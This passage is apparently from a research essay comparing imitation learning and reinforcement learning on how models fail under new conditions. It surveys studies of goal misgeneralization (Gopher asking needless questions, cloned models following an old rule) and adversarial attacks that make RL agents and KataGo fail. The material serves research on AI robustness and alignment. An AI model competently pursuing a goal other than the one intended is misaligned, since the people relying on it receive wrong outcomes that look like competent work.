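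Brown and Young used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the difference between predicted and observed outcomes, including "neither". They fitted the method and simpler alternatives to three-quarters of the training sequences and tested them on the rest.

| Prediction method | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0.368 |
| Simulating only the last stage | 0.207 |
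| Simulating both stages at once | 0.155 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 |

Ignoring the first stage made the predictions much worse, which confirms that early training matters. Ignoring only the order of the stages made almost no difference. Accounting for order helped more when the researchers fitted the method to one-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage ones. The divergence was then 0.185, compared with 0.202 without order. Brown and Young accept that order explains little of the overall variation in preferences, and that their method may not fully capture its effects.

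Another weakness is the assumption that an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Such a sum could not accurately describe an agent that pursued red crosses but ignored other crosses and other red objects. When Brown and Young fitted values directly to each agent's choices, the lowest possible divergence was 0.125 with a value for each feature and 0.092 with a value for each object, which suggests that some preferences depend on particular combinations of colour and shape. Because the divergence stays above zero even with a value for each object, no set of values fits the agents' behaviour perfectly.

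With all the fitting data, the method identified the preferred object in 88% of pairs when the researchers counted "neither" as an outcome, but in 79% when they excluded those episodes. Excluding them can only change which pairs show a large enough preference to count, not which object the method favours. For example, if an agent chose one object in 6 episodes and the other in 2, the difference is 4 percentage points out of 100 episodes, but 50 points out of the 8 in which it chose either object. The method therefore probably does worse on objects the agents seldom pursued.

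### Whether a ranking amounts to a goal

A consistent ranking is weaker evidence of a goal than it may seem. A toy robot that steers towards the brighter of two lamps would also rank lamps consistently, because its response to each depends only on brightness. Similarly, a maze agent could respond more strongly to objects that look more like its training object. The scores do not show whether the agent took an efficient route, which the agents-and-devices test takes into account, or whether it would travel further for a higher-scoring object.

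In language models, consistent choices have not predicted effort. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as policies or saving the lives of different groups. One ranking per model and topic predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The researchers then had the models write essays and other texts for a competition, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Directly urging the models to do well raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%, so they could write better texts.

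The maze agents express a preference by travelling to an object, so their preferences are closer to behaviour than this. But the result is a reason not to assume that a ranking measured in one kind of choice will guide a system's behaviour in other situations.

### Cloned agents and larger models

Brown and Young's results come from one network design, one RL algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Larger models may well choose more consistently. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that as language models grow, their preferences contain fewer cycles and are better fitted by a single set of scores. These models are trained with both imitation and RL, so the finding does not show which of the two causes the consistency.

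As in CoinRun, the experiment lacks a control in which an imitator is trained on the same task. Researchers could train imitators to copy a program that takes the shortest route to one object, then test them on the same 276 pairs. If the imitators' scores predicted held-out choices about as well as the RL agents' scores did, RL would not be needed to explain the consistency. The comparison would need to report how often each agent reached neither object, since an imitator that almost never reached either one could still have a consistent ranking.

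## Imitators that follow a wrong rule and RL agents that break down

Imitation-trained models can competently follow a wrong rule, and RL agents can break down, contrary to the common view. Researchers found most known exceptions by searching for failures or building tasks to produce them, so these cases are weak evidence of how often each kind of failure occurs. They are more useful for working out what makes one kind more likely than the other.

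### Shortcuts in image classifiers

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can work reliably and still give wrong answers. Shah and colleagues collect several published examples. In one, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies and deliberately chose wolf pictures that all had snow in them. It answered "wolf" when there was snow and "husky" when there wasn't, regardless of the animal. Another classifier was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, presumably because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. A third was more likely to detect pneumonia in X-rays from hospitals whose patients were in worse health.

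These classifiers had not fallen back on a default answer. Their answers still depended on the picture, but on the wrong part of it.

Shah and colleagues interpret the examples as goal misgeneralization, with "detect snow" as the wrong goal, but it is unclear whether they are right. The wolf classifier clearly kept a skill, but single predictions are not enough to show that it was pursuing a goal. Their definition also requires that a little tuning would teach the classifier to tell the animals apart in the new pictures, which the examples do not show.

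### Causal confusion in cloned drivers

A cloned policy can mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first gets images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both match the recordings well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake only when the light is already on.

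Some invented numbers show why training does not reveal the problem. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes five times, for 20 frames each time. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. Then

P(brake | light on) = 95/100 = 95%

P(brake | light off) = 5/900 ≈ 0.6%

The rule "brake if the light is on" matches the driver's action in 990 of the 1,000 frames. Each time the driver brakes, the rule is wrong only in the first frame, when the driver reacts to a hazard, and in the first frame after the braking ends. When the network drives, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes and the light never comes on. If something else applied the brake, the network would never release it.

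*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) describes the error as confusing two probabilities. Cloning learns P(brake | light on), which is 95% here. A good driver's behaviour depends instead on P(brake | do(light on)), the chance that the driver would brake if someone else switched the light on. The light has no effect on the driver, so this is the overall rate of braking, 10%. The mistake is also called the "latching problem", which *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains as the imitator latching on to correlations between the current action and earlier events.

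de Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but let some of them see the expert's previous action. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. Those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the extra information made the network better at predicting the expert's moves and worse at playing.

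They also cite an earlier experiment with cloned drivers in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Networks given the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than networks without them, but averaged more interventions (2.9 compared with 1.3) and more collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4). The collision counts varied widely, and the experiment did not separate causal confusion from other ways extra inputs can hurt performance.

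The brake-light driver shows a capability failure, even though it consistently follows a (wrong) rule. It would drive into a pedestrian if the light were off and stay stopped on an empty road if the light were on. No destination or other outcome explains both behaviors, so the driver isn't pursuing a wrong goal.

### A language model that asks a needless question

The clearest competent failure without RL comes from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues prompted it with ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknown variables. The computer asks for the value of each variable and then gives the answer.

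They then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. With one or three unknowns, it generally asked for each value and then answered. With no unknowns, it asked a needless question. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked what 6 was, and after the user replied "6", it correctly answered 8. The prompt's opening instructions had said that expressions might contain no unknowns and the computer gives the answer once it knows all the values.

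Shah and colleagues describe the wrong goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. Gopher did more than copy the format of the examples, since a model that only did that would have asked two questions every time. It also kept the skills it needed for the intended task, apart from some arithmetic mistakes. The case therefore fits their definition of goal misgeneralization well. Still, a needless question does little harm, and a short dialogue gives a model few chances to show that it would pursue a goal despite difficulties. Gopher also learned this task from its prompt, with no change to its weights, so the result may not carry over to wrong rules learned in training.

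Shah and colleagues also construct a toy example that involves no RL. An assistant learns to book flights by finding weights for price, stops and night travel that predict a customer's past choices, and these three weights are its explicit goal. The customer strongly prefers non-stop flights and also likes cheap daytime ones. In both recorded choices, however, the preference for non-stop flights determines which flight the customer picks, so the records also fit a customer who likes expensive night flights. If the assistant learns weights that match that other customer, it competently books the worst flight available.

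### RL agents trained on too few levels

RL agents often fail on new levels of a game they have mastered. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun to measure this (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). They trained some PPO agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an effectively unlimited supply, then tested them on new levels with the coin in its usual place at the far end. The table gives the share of levels solved, averaged over five training runs.

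| Training levels | Three-layer network: training levels | Three-layer network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

The deeper network needed about 4,000 levels to do nearly as well on new levels as on familiar ones, while the three-layer network needed about 16,000. The number of levels needed also depends on the game. Agents trained on 1,000 random mazes solved 92% of those mazes but only 68% of new ones, and the gap did not close completely until they trained on 128,000 mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun, with several coins scattered across platforms, agents trained on 100 levels earned an average reward of 14.0 on those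 levels and 2.2 on new ones.

The failures in ordinary CoinRun are capability failures. The coin was at the far end, so an agent that competently ran there would have collected it, whichever of the two goals it had learned. An agent that missed the coin must have died or run out of time. This is a mild test because the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, but agents trained on few levels can still fail it.

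### Opponents that make a robot fall over

An RL agent can break down suddenly even after long training against a capable opponent. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied simulated humanoid robots that had learned competitive games by self-play, in which agents train against copies or earlier versions of themselves and their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers kept the runner fixed and used RL to train a new blocker against it, for less than 3% as many steps as the runner had trained.

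The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up. The runner often fell over even though the blocker had not touched it. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker.

The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner won 99% of games against the new blocker, so it could still run, and seeing the blocker must have disrupted it. Against an ordinary blocker, hiding the position raised the same runner's losses from 47% of games to 78%.

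The runner had not trained against anything like blockers that moved at random or lay limp, yet these blockers won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the collapse. In a penalty shoot-out, however, random and limp opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so some of the agents were less robust.

This is a capability failure, since falling over serves no apparent goal. But as with the fooling images, the 86% does not measure how common such failures are, because the researchers trained the blocker to cause them.

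After the runner trained further against the new blocker, the blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. Another blocker trained against the improved runner then won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying in the runner's path and tripping it. Gleave and colleagues take this change in tactics as a sign that the extra training had protected the runner from confusion, and that more such training might help.

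### Go programs that misjudge rings of stones

In the board game Go, players capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by searching ahead. A "visit" is one step of that search, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced a program that beats KataGo but that amateurs can beat. The program leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around some of the program's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe. The attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move and could still win at 10 million. One author learned to carry it out without the program's help.

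In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained a new adversary against each defended program.

| Defence | Adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Starting some self-play games from ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then a defender | 42% |
| Replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer | 78% |

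The first two defences worked well against attacks the programs had already faced. But small changes to the size of the ring or the stones inside it defeated the programs again, although people find these variations about equally easy to handle. The researchers also found an attack without rings, which won 91% of games at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, which lets the opponent revive a dead group.

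More search makes the attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI, reports that one adversary's win rate against KataGo's December 2023 network fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. A later adversary achieved the 56% win rate in the table against a stronger network from May 2024.

More recent results are mixed. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), trained two networks on a million games between strong human players and had the original adversary play each from positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the purely convolutional network, but in only 24% against the one that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. They did not train a new adversary against the better network, though newly trained adversaries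 had defeated the earlier defences. Their results also show that imitation-trained networks can make the same mistake without RL.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, described the repairs in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* in March 2026. After training on added examples, KataGo correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to misjudge. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings and neighbouring groups can combine in too many ways to cover with examples. In August and September 2026, the KataGo project moved its self-play to transformer networks, which it describes as stronger and more efficient. Greater strength does not guarantee a fix, since the weakness survived in programs that were already superhuman.

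These blunders are narrow capability failures. KataGo still plays to win, and no other goal explains why it lets the ring die. It cannot judge one kind of shape, but the rest of its play remains excellent. The mistake is specific and repeatable, so "breaking down" describes it poorly.

### Whether the training data explain the kind of failure

One explanation for these cases is that the kind of failure depends mainly on the training data. Langosco and colleagues gave two conditions for goal misgeneralization, varied training and a proxy for the intended goal, and this explanation applies them to both imitation and RL. On this view, models trained on too little variety fail because they lose capability, while models whose training varied everything except a misleading cue competently pursue the wrong goal.

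Results from CoinRun support this. Agents trained on 100 levels failed a third of new levels even with the coin in its usual place. Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained on 100,000 levels, kept their skills but ran past the coin when it was placed elsewhere. Both groups learned by PPO from a reward for getting the coin. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different versions of the game and different tests. Gopher fits the same pattern without RL. The numbers and variables in its examples varied, but every example required a question before the answer.

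Adding randomness helps under both training methods, which fits the explanation. Zhang and colleagues improved cloned policies by adding noise to the expert's actions while recording demonstrations. Cobbe and colleagues improved RL agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels by sometimes replacing their chosen actions with random ones. This improved performance on new levels more than standard methods against overfitting did, such as penalizing large weights.

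The Go results are harder to explain this way. KataGo's current training run contains more than 106 million games, but Wu says that rings are very rare in self-play. The amount of data is therefore a poor measure of its variety. Yet nine rounds of deliberate attacks supplied many rings, and the program still failed on new ones. The rings may not have been varied enough, but researchers could say that after any failure. The explanation is testable only if they say in advance which variation should matter, as when they moved the coin in 2% of training levels.

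The choice of network also affects how often these models fail. Trained on the same 500 CoinRun levels, the deeper network solved 80% of new levels and the three-layer network solved 71%. Ju and colleagues also reduced the success of the ring attack by changing only the network.

The training method still matters indirectly because it affects which data the model sees. An RL agent that braked only when the light was on would soon crash in training and lose reward. A cloned driver doesn't test its rule this way, so De Haan and colleagues add a test. They train a single network that can ignore any chosen set of inputs, so it contains many candidate drivers. They then find the best one by running several and comparing rewards, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the candidates disagree. Asking the expert is still imitation, and it took far fewer questions than DAgger. As with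 compounding errors, interaction corrects the problem, with or without rewards.

Trial and error can expose a false cue only if the agent's own actions can separate it from the real one. A driver can do this by braking while the light is off, but the CoinRun agent cannot move the coin. The reward itself can also favour a false cue. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which rewards learned from people's comparisons of robot behaviour depended on misleading cues, even when there were many comparisons. An agent trained on such a reward would score higher by following the cue, so further practice would strengthen the mistake.

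## Direct comparisons of imitation and RL on new tasks

When researchers train models both ways on the same task, the RL-trained model usually succeeds more often on new versions of it. Much of this advantage seems to be due to the data each method learns from. In several recent experiments, imitation matched or beat RL once it had more data or more varied data. Most of these experiments record only whether a model succeeded, so they provide less evidence about how the models fail.

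### Navigation and robot control

Song (2025), *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, trained a behaviour-cloned agent and a PPO agent from scratch to navigate to a target in simulated indoor scenes. At each step, the agent sees the view ahead and is given the target's distance and direction. It then moves forward 25 centimetres, turns 10 degrees or stops. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the target. A run also ends after 500 steps or 200 collisions. Both agents used the same network design, except that the PPO agent also had a critic.

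Song used four training scenes, with 2,000 pairs of starting points and targets in each. The clone learned from the shortest route for each pair, while PPO learned from its own attempts at the same pairs. The clone succeeded on about 96% of routes from its training data but did worse on new pairs in the same scenes, where PPO succeeded 96.75% of the time. PPO also did better than the clone in 14 new scenes.

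A second measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), helps to explain the difference. Let Sᵢ be 1 if run i succeeds and 0 if it fails, lᵢ the length of the shortest route and pᵢ the length of the agent's route. Then

SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ × lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

If the shortest route is 10 metres, a successful run of 12.5 metres counts as 0.8. An agent's SPL therefore equals its success rate only if all its successful runs took the shortest route.

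SPL falls below the success rate when a model reaches the target by a longer route than necessary. The clone's two scores were equal, so it either took the shortest route or failed. PPO's SPL was lower than its success rate, so it sometimes reached the target by a longer route. The clone's failure to recover from any wrong turn fits the compounding-error argument, since recordings of shortest routes do not show how to recover from a mistake.

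The scores do not show how the clone failed. It might have pushed against a wall until it reached 200 collisions or wandered for 500 steps, which would be capability failures. It might also have stopped in the wrong place. If it walked there efficiently, that could be goal misgeneralization, but the clone received the target's distance and direction at every step, so it had little opportunity to learn a different target.

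Song then gave the clone the shortest routes for another 2,000 pairs in each scene. On new pairs and in new scenes, its SPL rose almost to PPO's, but its success rate remained well below PPO's. Song attributes the remaining gap to "stitching", in which RL joins fragments of earlier runs, many of them failures, into routes it has never taken. If so, even unlimited shortest-route recordings would not close the gap.

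That prediction seems too strong. Every position in a scene is the start of some shortest route, so enough recordings would include a route from wherever a wrong turn took the clone. Only its memory of how it got there would be unfamiliar. The experiment also does not distinguish stitching from the simpler explanation that PPO had practised recovering from its own mistakes.

At every step, PPO's reward included the reduction in the agent's walking distance to the target, which the training program calculated from a map. The agent could therefore learn whether each step was a good one, even after a mistake. When Song removed this part of the reward, PPO failed completely. An expert provides similar guidance in DAgger, so PPO may have succeeded more because it had guidance on its own runs than because it learned from rewards.

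RL also has an advantage in fine-tuning robots. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compares it with SFT on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. In unfamiliar situations, RL was much better than SFT when the change affected how the robot had to carry out the task, moderately better when it affected meaning, and about equal when it affected only what the robot saw. RL's lead may have been largest in carrying out the task because RL gives the robot practice in correcting its own movements.

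*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the average success rates in that experiment were about 75% for RL and 55% for SFT in unfamiliar situations, and about 94% and 78% in familiar ones. RL therefore led by 16 points in familiar situations and 20 points in unfamiliar ones, so most of its lead in unfamiliar situations may reflect greater skill at the task. When the researchers repeated the training, SFT did better than in the original experiment but was still clearly behind RL in both kinds of situation.

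### Rewards without interaction

Cloning and PPO differ both in what they learn from and in which situations they learn. Two other methods combine these features differently:

| | Situations from recordings | Situations the learner reaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert's actions** | Behaviour cloning | DAgger |
| **Rewards** | Offline RL | Online RL, such as PPO |

If rewards by themselves improve performance on new tasks, offline RL should do better than cloning on the same recordings. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested this on the 16 Procgen games in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded a million steps of expert play by PPO agents on 200 levels of each game, then trained clones and three kinds of offline RL agent on them. Averaged over the games, the clones did better than every kind of offline RL agent, on both the training levels and 100 new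 ones. Online PPO did better than both the clones and the offline RL agents.

Cloning kept its lead over offline RL when half the recordings came from a PPO agent that was half as good as the expert. Offline RL matched or beat cloning on most games only when the agents trained on recordings of mixed quality from a single level and were tested on that level.

One reason may be how offline RL handles actions missing from the recordings. The agent cannot try them, so many methods deliberately underestimate their value. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that uneven underestimates do more harm than large ones. They studied tasks with a symmetry, such as moving a robot arm whose shoulder may be anywhere on a circle. An agent trained at four points on the circle can perform optimally at all the others if its underestimates, however large, are the same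 at equivalent points and it still values the best actions far enough above the rest. With smaller but uneven underestimates, it can do arbitrarily worse. Recordings that cover some situations better than others tend to produce this unevenness.

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) found in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that two offline RL methods generally did better than cloning on new tasks, the opposite of Mediratta and colleagues' result. All three methods used the same network design. The tasks required several agents to cooperate, such as robots fetching shelves in a warehouse, and the test tasks had different layouts or team sizes from the training tasks.

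The quality of the recordings may explain part of the disagreement. Hidaoui and colleagues recorded an online RL system at intervals as it learned, so their recordings included its early, unskilled play. Cloning copies poor moves along with good ones, while offline RL can use the rewards to tell them apart. Offline RL's lead was larger with recordings of mixed quality. In one game where most recordings showed expert play, one offline RL method got worse as the number of training tasks grew. But quality cannot be the whole explanation, because cloning also outperformed offline RL on the mixed-quality recordings from Procgen.

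Both groups found that making the training data more varied helped more than adding more of it. When Mediratta and colleagues spread the same million steps over 100,000 levels instead of 200, scores on new levels rose considerably. When they recorded ten million steps on the original 200 levels, scores rose only slightly. The PPO experts may partly explain the benefit of variety, because they were also trained on the larger sets of levels and may have played in a less level-specific way. Hidaoui and colleagues found that recording more steps in the warehouse improved results only on the training tasks, while adding tasks improved results on new ones.

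On Procgen, rewards do not explain PPO's lead over cloning, since offline RL also had rewards but did not match PPO. The number of steps probably does not explain it either, because ten times as many recorded steps made little difference. The most plausible cause is PPO's experience of its own mistakes, although Mediratta and colleagues did not test DAgger, the method that would isolate this cause.

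### Language models under a changed rule

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) published the best-known comparison of fine-tuned language models, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images, with some SFT on each task. They then continued training separate copies with either SFT or PPO, using the same amount of computation for each.

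In one task, the model combines the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It answers with compass directions such as "north" in training, but must use commands such as "left" in the test. The prompt always states the rule that applies. Separate experiments kept the rules the same and changed only what the model saw, from black cards to red ones or from New York to other cities.

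| Test | Before further training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards in images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Streets in text, new commands | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Streets in images, new commands | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards in images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Streets in images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

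The scores for new commands are the share of individual steps the model got right, while the other scores are the share of whole tasks it completed.

RL improved the score on every test and further SFT lowered it, but some of the changes are less impressive than they look. The test in new cities has only 18 routes. The initial model completed 3 of them, the RL model 14 and the model given further SFT 2, so the decline after SFT is a single route. In the image version with new commands, neither model completed more than 1% of routes, although the RL model got 45% of individual steps right.

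Feedback during RL also mattered. A checking program told the model when an answer was wrong and let it try again. On the text version of the card game, RL raised the score under the new values by about 6 points with ten attempts per problem, but by only 0.5 points with one. The main SFT examples contained only correct first answers. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and the checker's replies, but the model still got worse under the new values. They concluded that the cause was SFT itself rather than its data. However, the examples with mistakes, though more varied than the original ones, still taught only one set of card values.

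### Imitators that follow the old rule

In one failure that Chu and colleagues describe from the street task, the directions were to turn right to face northwest, and the prompt allowed only commands such as "left" and "right". The model answered "northwest", which was the correct direction but in the vocabulary from its training. Such answers became more common as SFT continued.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested how far this explains SFT's poor results. They fine-tuned two language models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban moves were "up", "down", "left" and "right" in training, but in one test the prompt renamed them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The researchers then repeated this test but accepted only the old names as answers. In the card game, they changed the values of the face cards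 and again tried scoring answers by the old rule.

The SFT models in this table learned from answers without reasoning, while the RL models had brief SFT on worked reasoning before RL.

| Task, model and training | Familiar rule | New rule | New rule in prompt, old rule in marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen, SFT | 98% | 0% | 93% |
| Sokoban, Qwen, RL | 90% | 69% | 0% |
| Sokoban, Llama, SFT | 92% | 0% | 90% |
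| Sokoban, Llama, RL | 43% | 28% | 0% |
| Cards, Qwen, SFT | 61% | 23% | 1% |
| Cards, Qwen, RL | 93% | 80% | 5% |
| Cards, Llama, SFT | 71% | 0% | 68% |
| Cards, Llama, RL | 92% | 87% | 0% |

In three of the four cases, the SFT model ignored the new rule and solved problems under the old one almost as well as before. A model that had broken down could not have solved 93% of the puzzles under any scoring rule. The exception was the Qwen model in the card game, which sometimes followed the new rule and almost never solved a problem under the old one.

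Llama's failure in the card game is close to goal misgeneralization, because the model still made 24 but counted a king as 10 when the prompt said it was worth 5. The Sokoban failure is harder to classify. The model chose good moves but used their old names, so in a game that recognized only the new names, it would have moved nothing and made no progress toward any goal. Even so, its mistakes were systematic, and someone who knew the training data could have predicted them.

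These results contradict the common view of both kinds of model. The imitators competently followed a wrong rule. The RL models rarely succeeded by the old rule, so most of their failures must have had another cause, which Lin and colleagues did not investigate. A Sokoban solution takes several moves, so an RL model that occasionally went back to the old names would also have scored 0% in the last column. Each card game problem needs only one answer, so the low scores there are better evidence that the RL models had abandoned the old rule.

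### Keeping skills the model already has

In the text version of the street task, Chu and colleagues' model got 80.8% of steps right with the new commands before further training. RL raised that accuracy by 11 percentage points and SFT lowered it by 79.5, so most of the difference between the two methods came from SFT destroying a skill the model already had. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure how well models retain such skills more than how well they learn new ones.

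RL may preserve old skills better because it trains on the model's own answers, so it mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gave fairly often. SFT raises the probability of whatever answer the example contains, even one the model would almost never have given.

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time and gives one of several correct answers the other 40%. The smallest change that makes it always right is to remove the wrong answers and keep the correct ones in their old proportions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the old one is then −ln 0.4, or about 0.9. If SFT instead teaches the model always to give one particular correct answer, which it previously gave once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. RL may not find the smallest change, but it learns from the model's own answers, which makes a small change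 more likely.

Lin and colleagues summarize two studies that support this account. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that SFT made models forget more than RL did and moved their outputs further from the original model's. Huan and colleagues found that RL on maths problems also improved models in other subjects, while SFT on maths often made them worse at tasks that did not involve reasoning.

To test whether SFT does poorly under new rules because it moves the model away from the original, Lin and colleagues added a penalty for that drift. The penalty improved performance under new rules, but less than varying the prompts did, and it could slightly reduce performance under the familiar rule. Drift therefore seems to explain only part of the problem.

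RL also cannot restore a lost skill when the model's answers do not vary in useful ways. Chu and colleagues started RL from a model that had received so much SFT that it got fewer than 1% of steps right with the new commands. RL did not help. It trained the model on compass directions, so answers in the old vocabulary continued to earn reward and nothing favoured the new vocabulary.

The argument about retention also applies to imitation, which should preserve old skills if the example answers are close to what the model would have produced itself, as in on-policy distillation. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on answers to maths problems from either a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, or a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained with RL. Both sets of answers improved its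 maths, but the copy's answers led to better results in other subjects than the stronger model's did.

### Variety and amount of data

Chu and colleagues had trained their model with SFT on one rule at a time, so it could ignore the part of the prompt that stated the rule. Lin and colleagues removed this shortcut by naming the four moves in each Sokoban example with random words and defining them in the prompt. The Qwen model still learned only from the expert's answers, but its success rate on puzzles with numbered moves rose from 0% to 89%, compared with 69% for RL. When the researchers graded its answers by the old names, its score fell from 93% to 0%, because the new training data had taught it to read the definitions.

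Varied prompts did not help with harder puzzles. On a larger grid with two boxes, the Qwen model solved 9% of puzzles after SFT with varied prompts, 19% after SFT without them, and 10% after RL. Adding worked reasoning to the varied examples raised the 9% to 40%. SFT with both varied prompts and worked reasoning did better than RL on every test of both models in both tasks, except on five-card problems, where the Llama model solved 23% after SFT and 37% after RL.

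This is good evidence that models trained with SFT can handle new rules, but weaker evidence that SFT is better than RL. Lin and colleagues took the worked reasoning from another model, Qwen3-8B, after training it on the same tasks with RL, and kept only its correct answers, so the SFT models benefited indirectly from RL. The Llama model also solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, which suggests that its RL training had not worked well.

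The length of training can also change the result. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths, but its results in other subjects were mixed. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% before fine-tuning to 55.1% on a programming test, and from 44.1% to 63.3% on a science test. On several tests, performance fell early in training before it recovered, so researchers who stopped early could have concluded that SFT does not generalize.

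Repeating examples was surprisingly useful. With the number of training steps and the batch size held constant, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9%, while one pass through 20,000 examples gave 46.8%. Fine-tuning on lower-quality solutions made the model worse than it was before any fine-tuning, with scores of 20.4% in programming and 38.4% in science. Smaller models gained less from the good solutions and tended to copy their length but not their reasoning. Ren and colleagues did not train an RL model for comparison, so their results show that SFT can generalize, but not whether it does so as well as RL.

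Hou and colleagues compared RL with SFT and tried to give both methods the same amount of data. RL generated eight answers to each maths question, while SFT would normally have had one correct answer to each. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on 12 tasks outside maths from 33.8 to 43.8. They then increased the data for SFT in stages.

| Data for SFT | Number of answers | Average outside maths |
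|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per question | About 15,000 | Below RL |
| As many correct answers as RL produced | About 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| As many answers as RL produced, right or wrong | About 138,000 | About equal to RL |
| The same number, in the best mixture of sources | About 138,000 | Above RL |

Imitating 98,000 answers with wrong conclusions improved the model, probably because many of them contained correct steps. Results outside maths improved when the researchers reduced the set to about 10,000 answers by removing the questions that RL had never answered correctly.

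Larger data sets may help because they contain more variety. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods used in the answers, and it identified 138, a few of them common and many rare. Larger data sets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on these sets used those methods, and succeeded with them, more often in other subjects.

They also analysed a simplified model in which each question has K correct methods, and demonstrations mostly use one of them. RL earns the same reward for any correct answer, so it learns all K methods about equally. SFT learns each method according to how often the demonstrations use it. If a new question can be solved by only one method, the RL model succeeds whichever method that is. The SFT model succeeds if the method's share of the demonstrations was at least 1/ln K, but it succeeds at most half the time if the share was 1/K or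 less. The analysis favours RL in one respect, because it assumes that RL learns from the exact average reward over all possible answers. In practice, RL learns from a limited number of sampled answers, which may never include a rare method.

In the best data mixture, 90% of the answers came from the RL-trained copy of the model and 10% from Qwen3-14B. SFT could therefore beat RL only after someone had run RL to produce the examples. The result suggests that imitation can transfer most of what a model learns through RL, including the ability to generalize, once good answers exist, but it does not show that imitation could have found those answers without rewards.

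### What a decisive experiment would record

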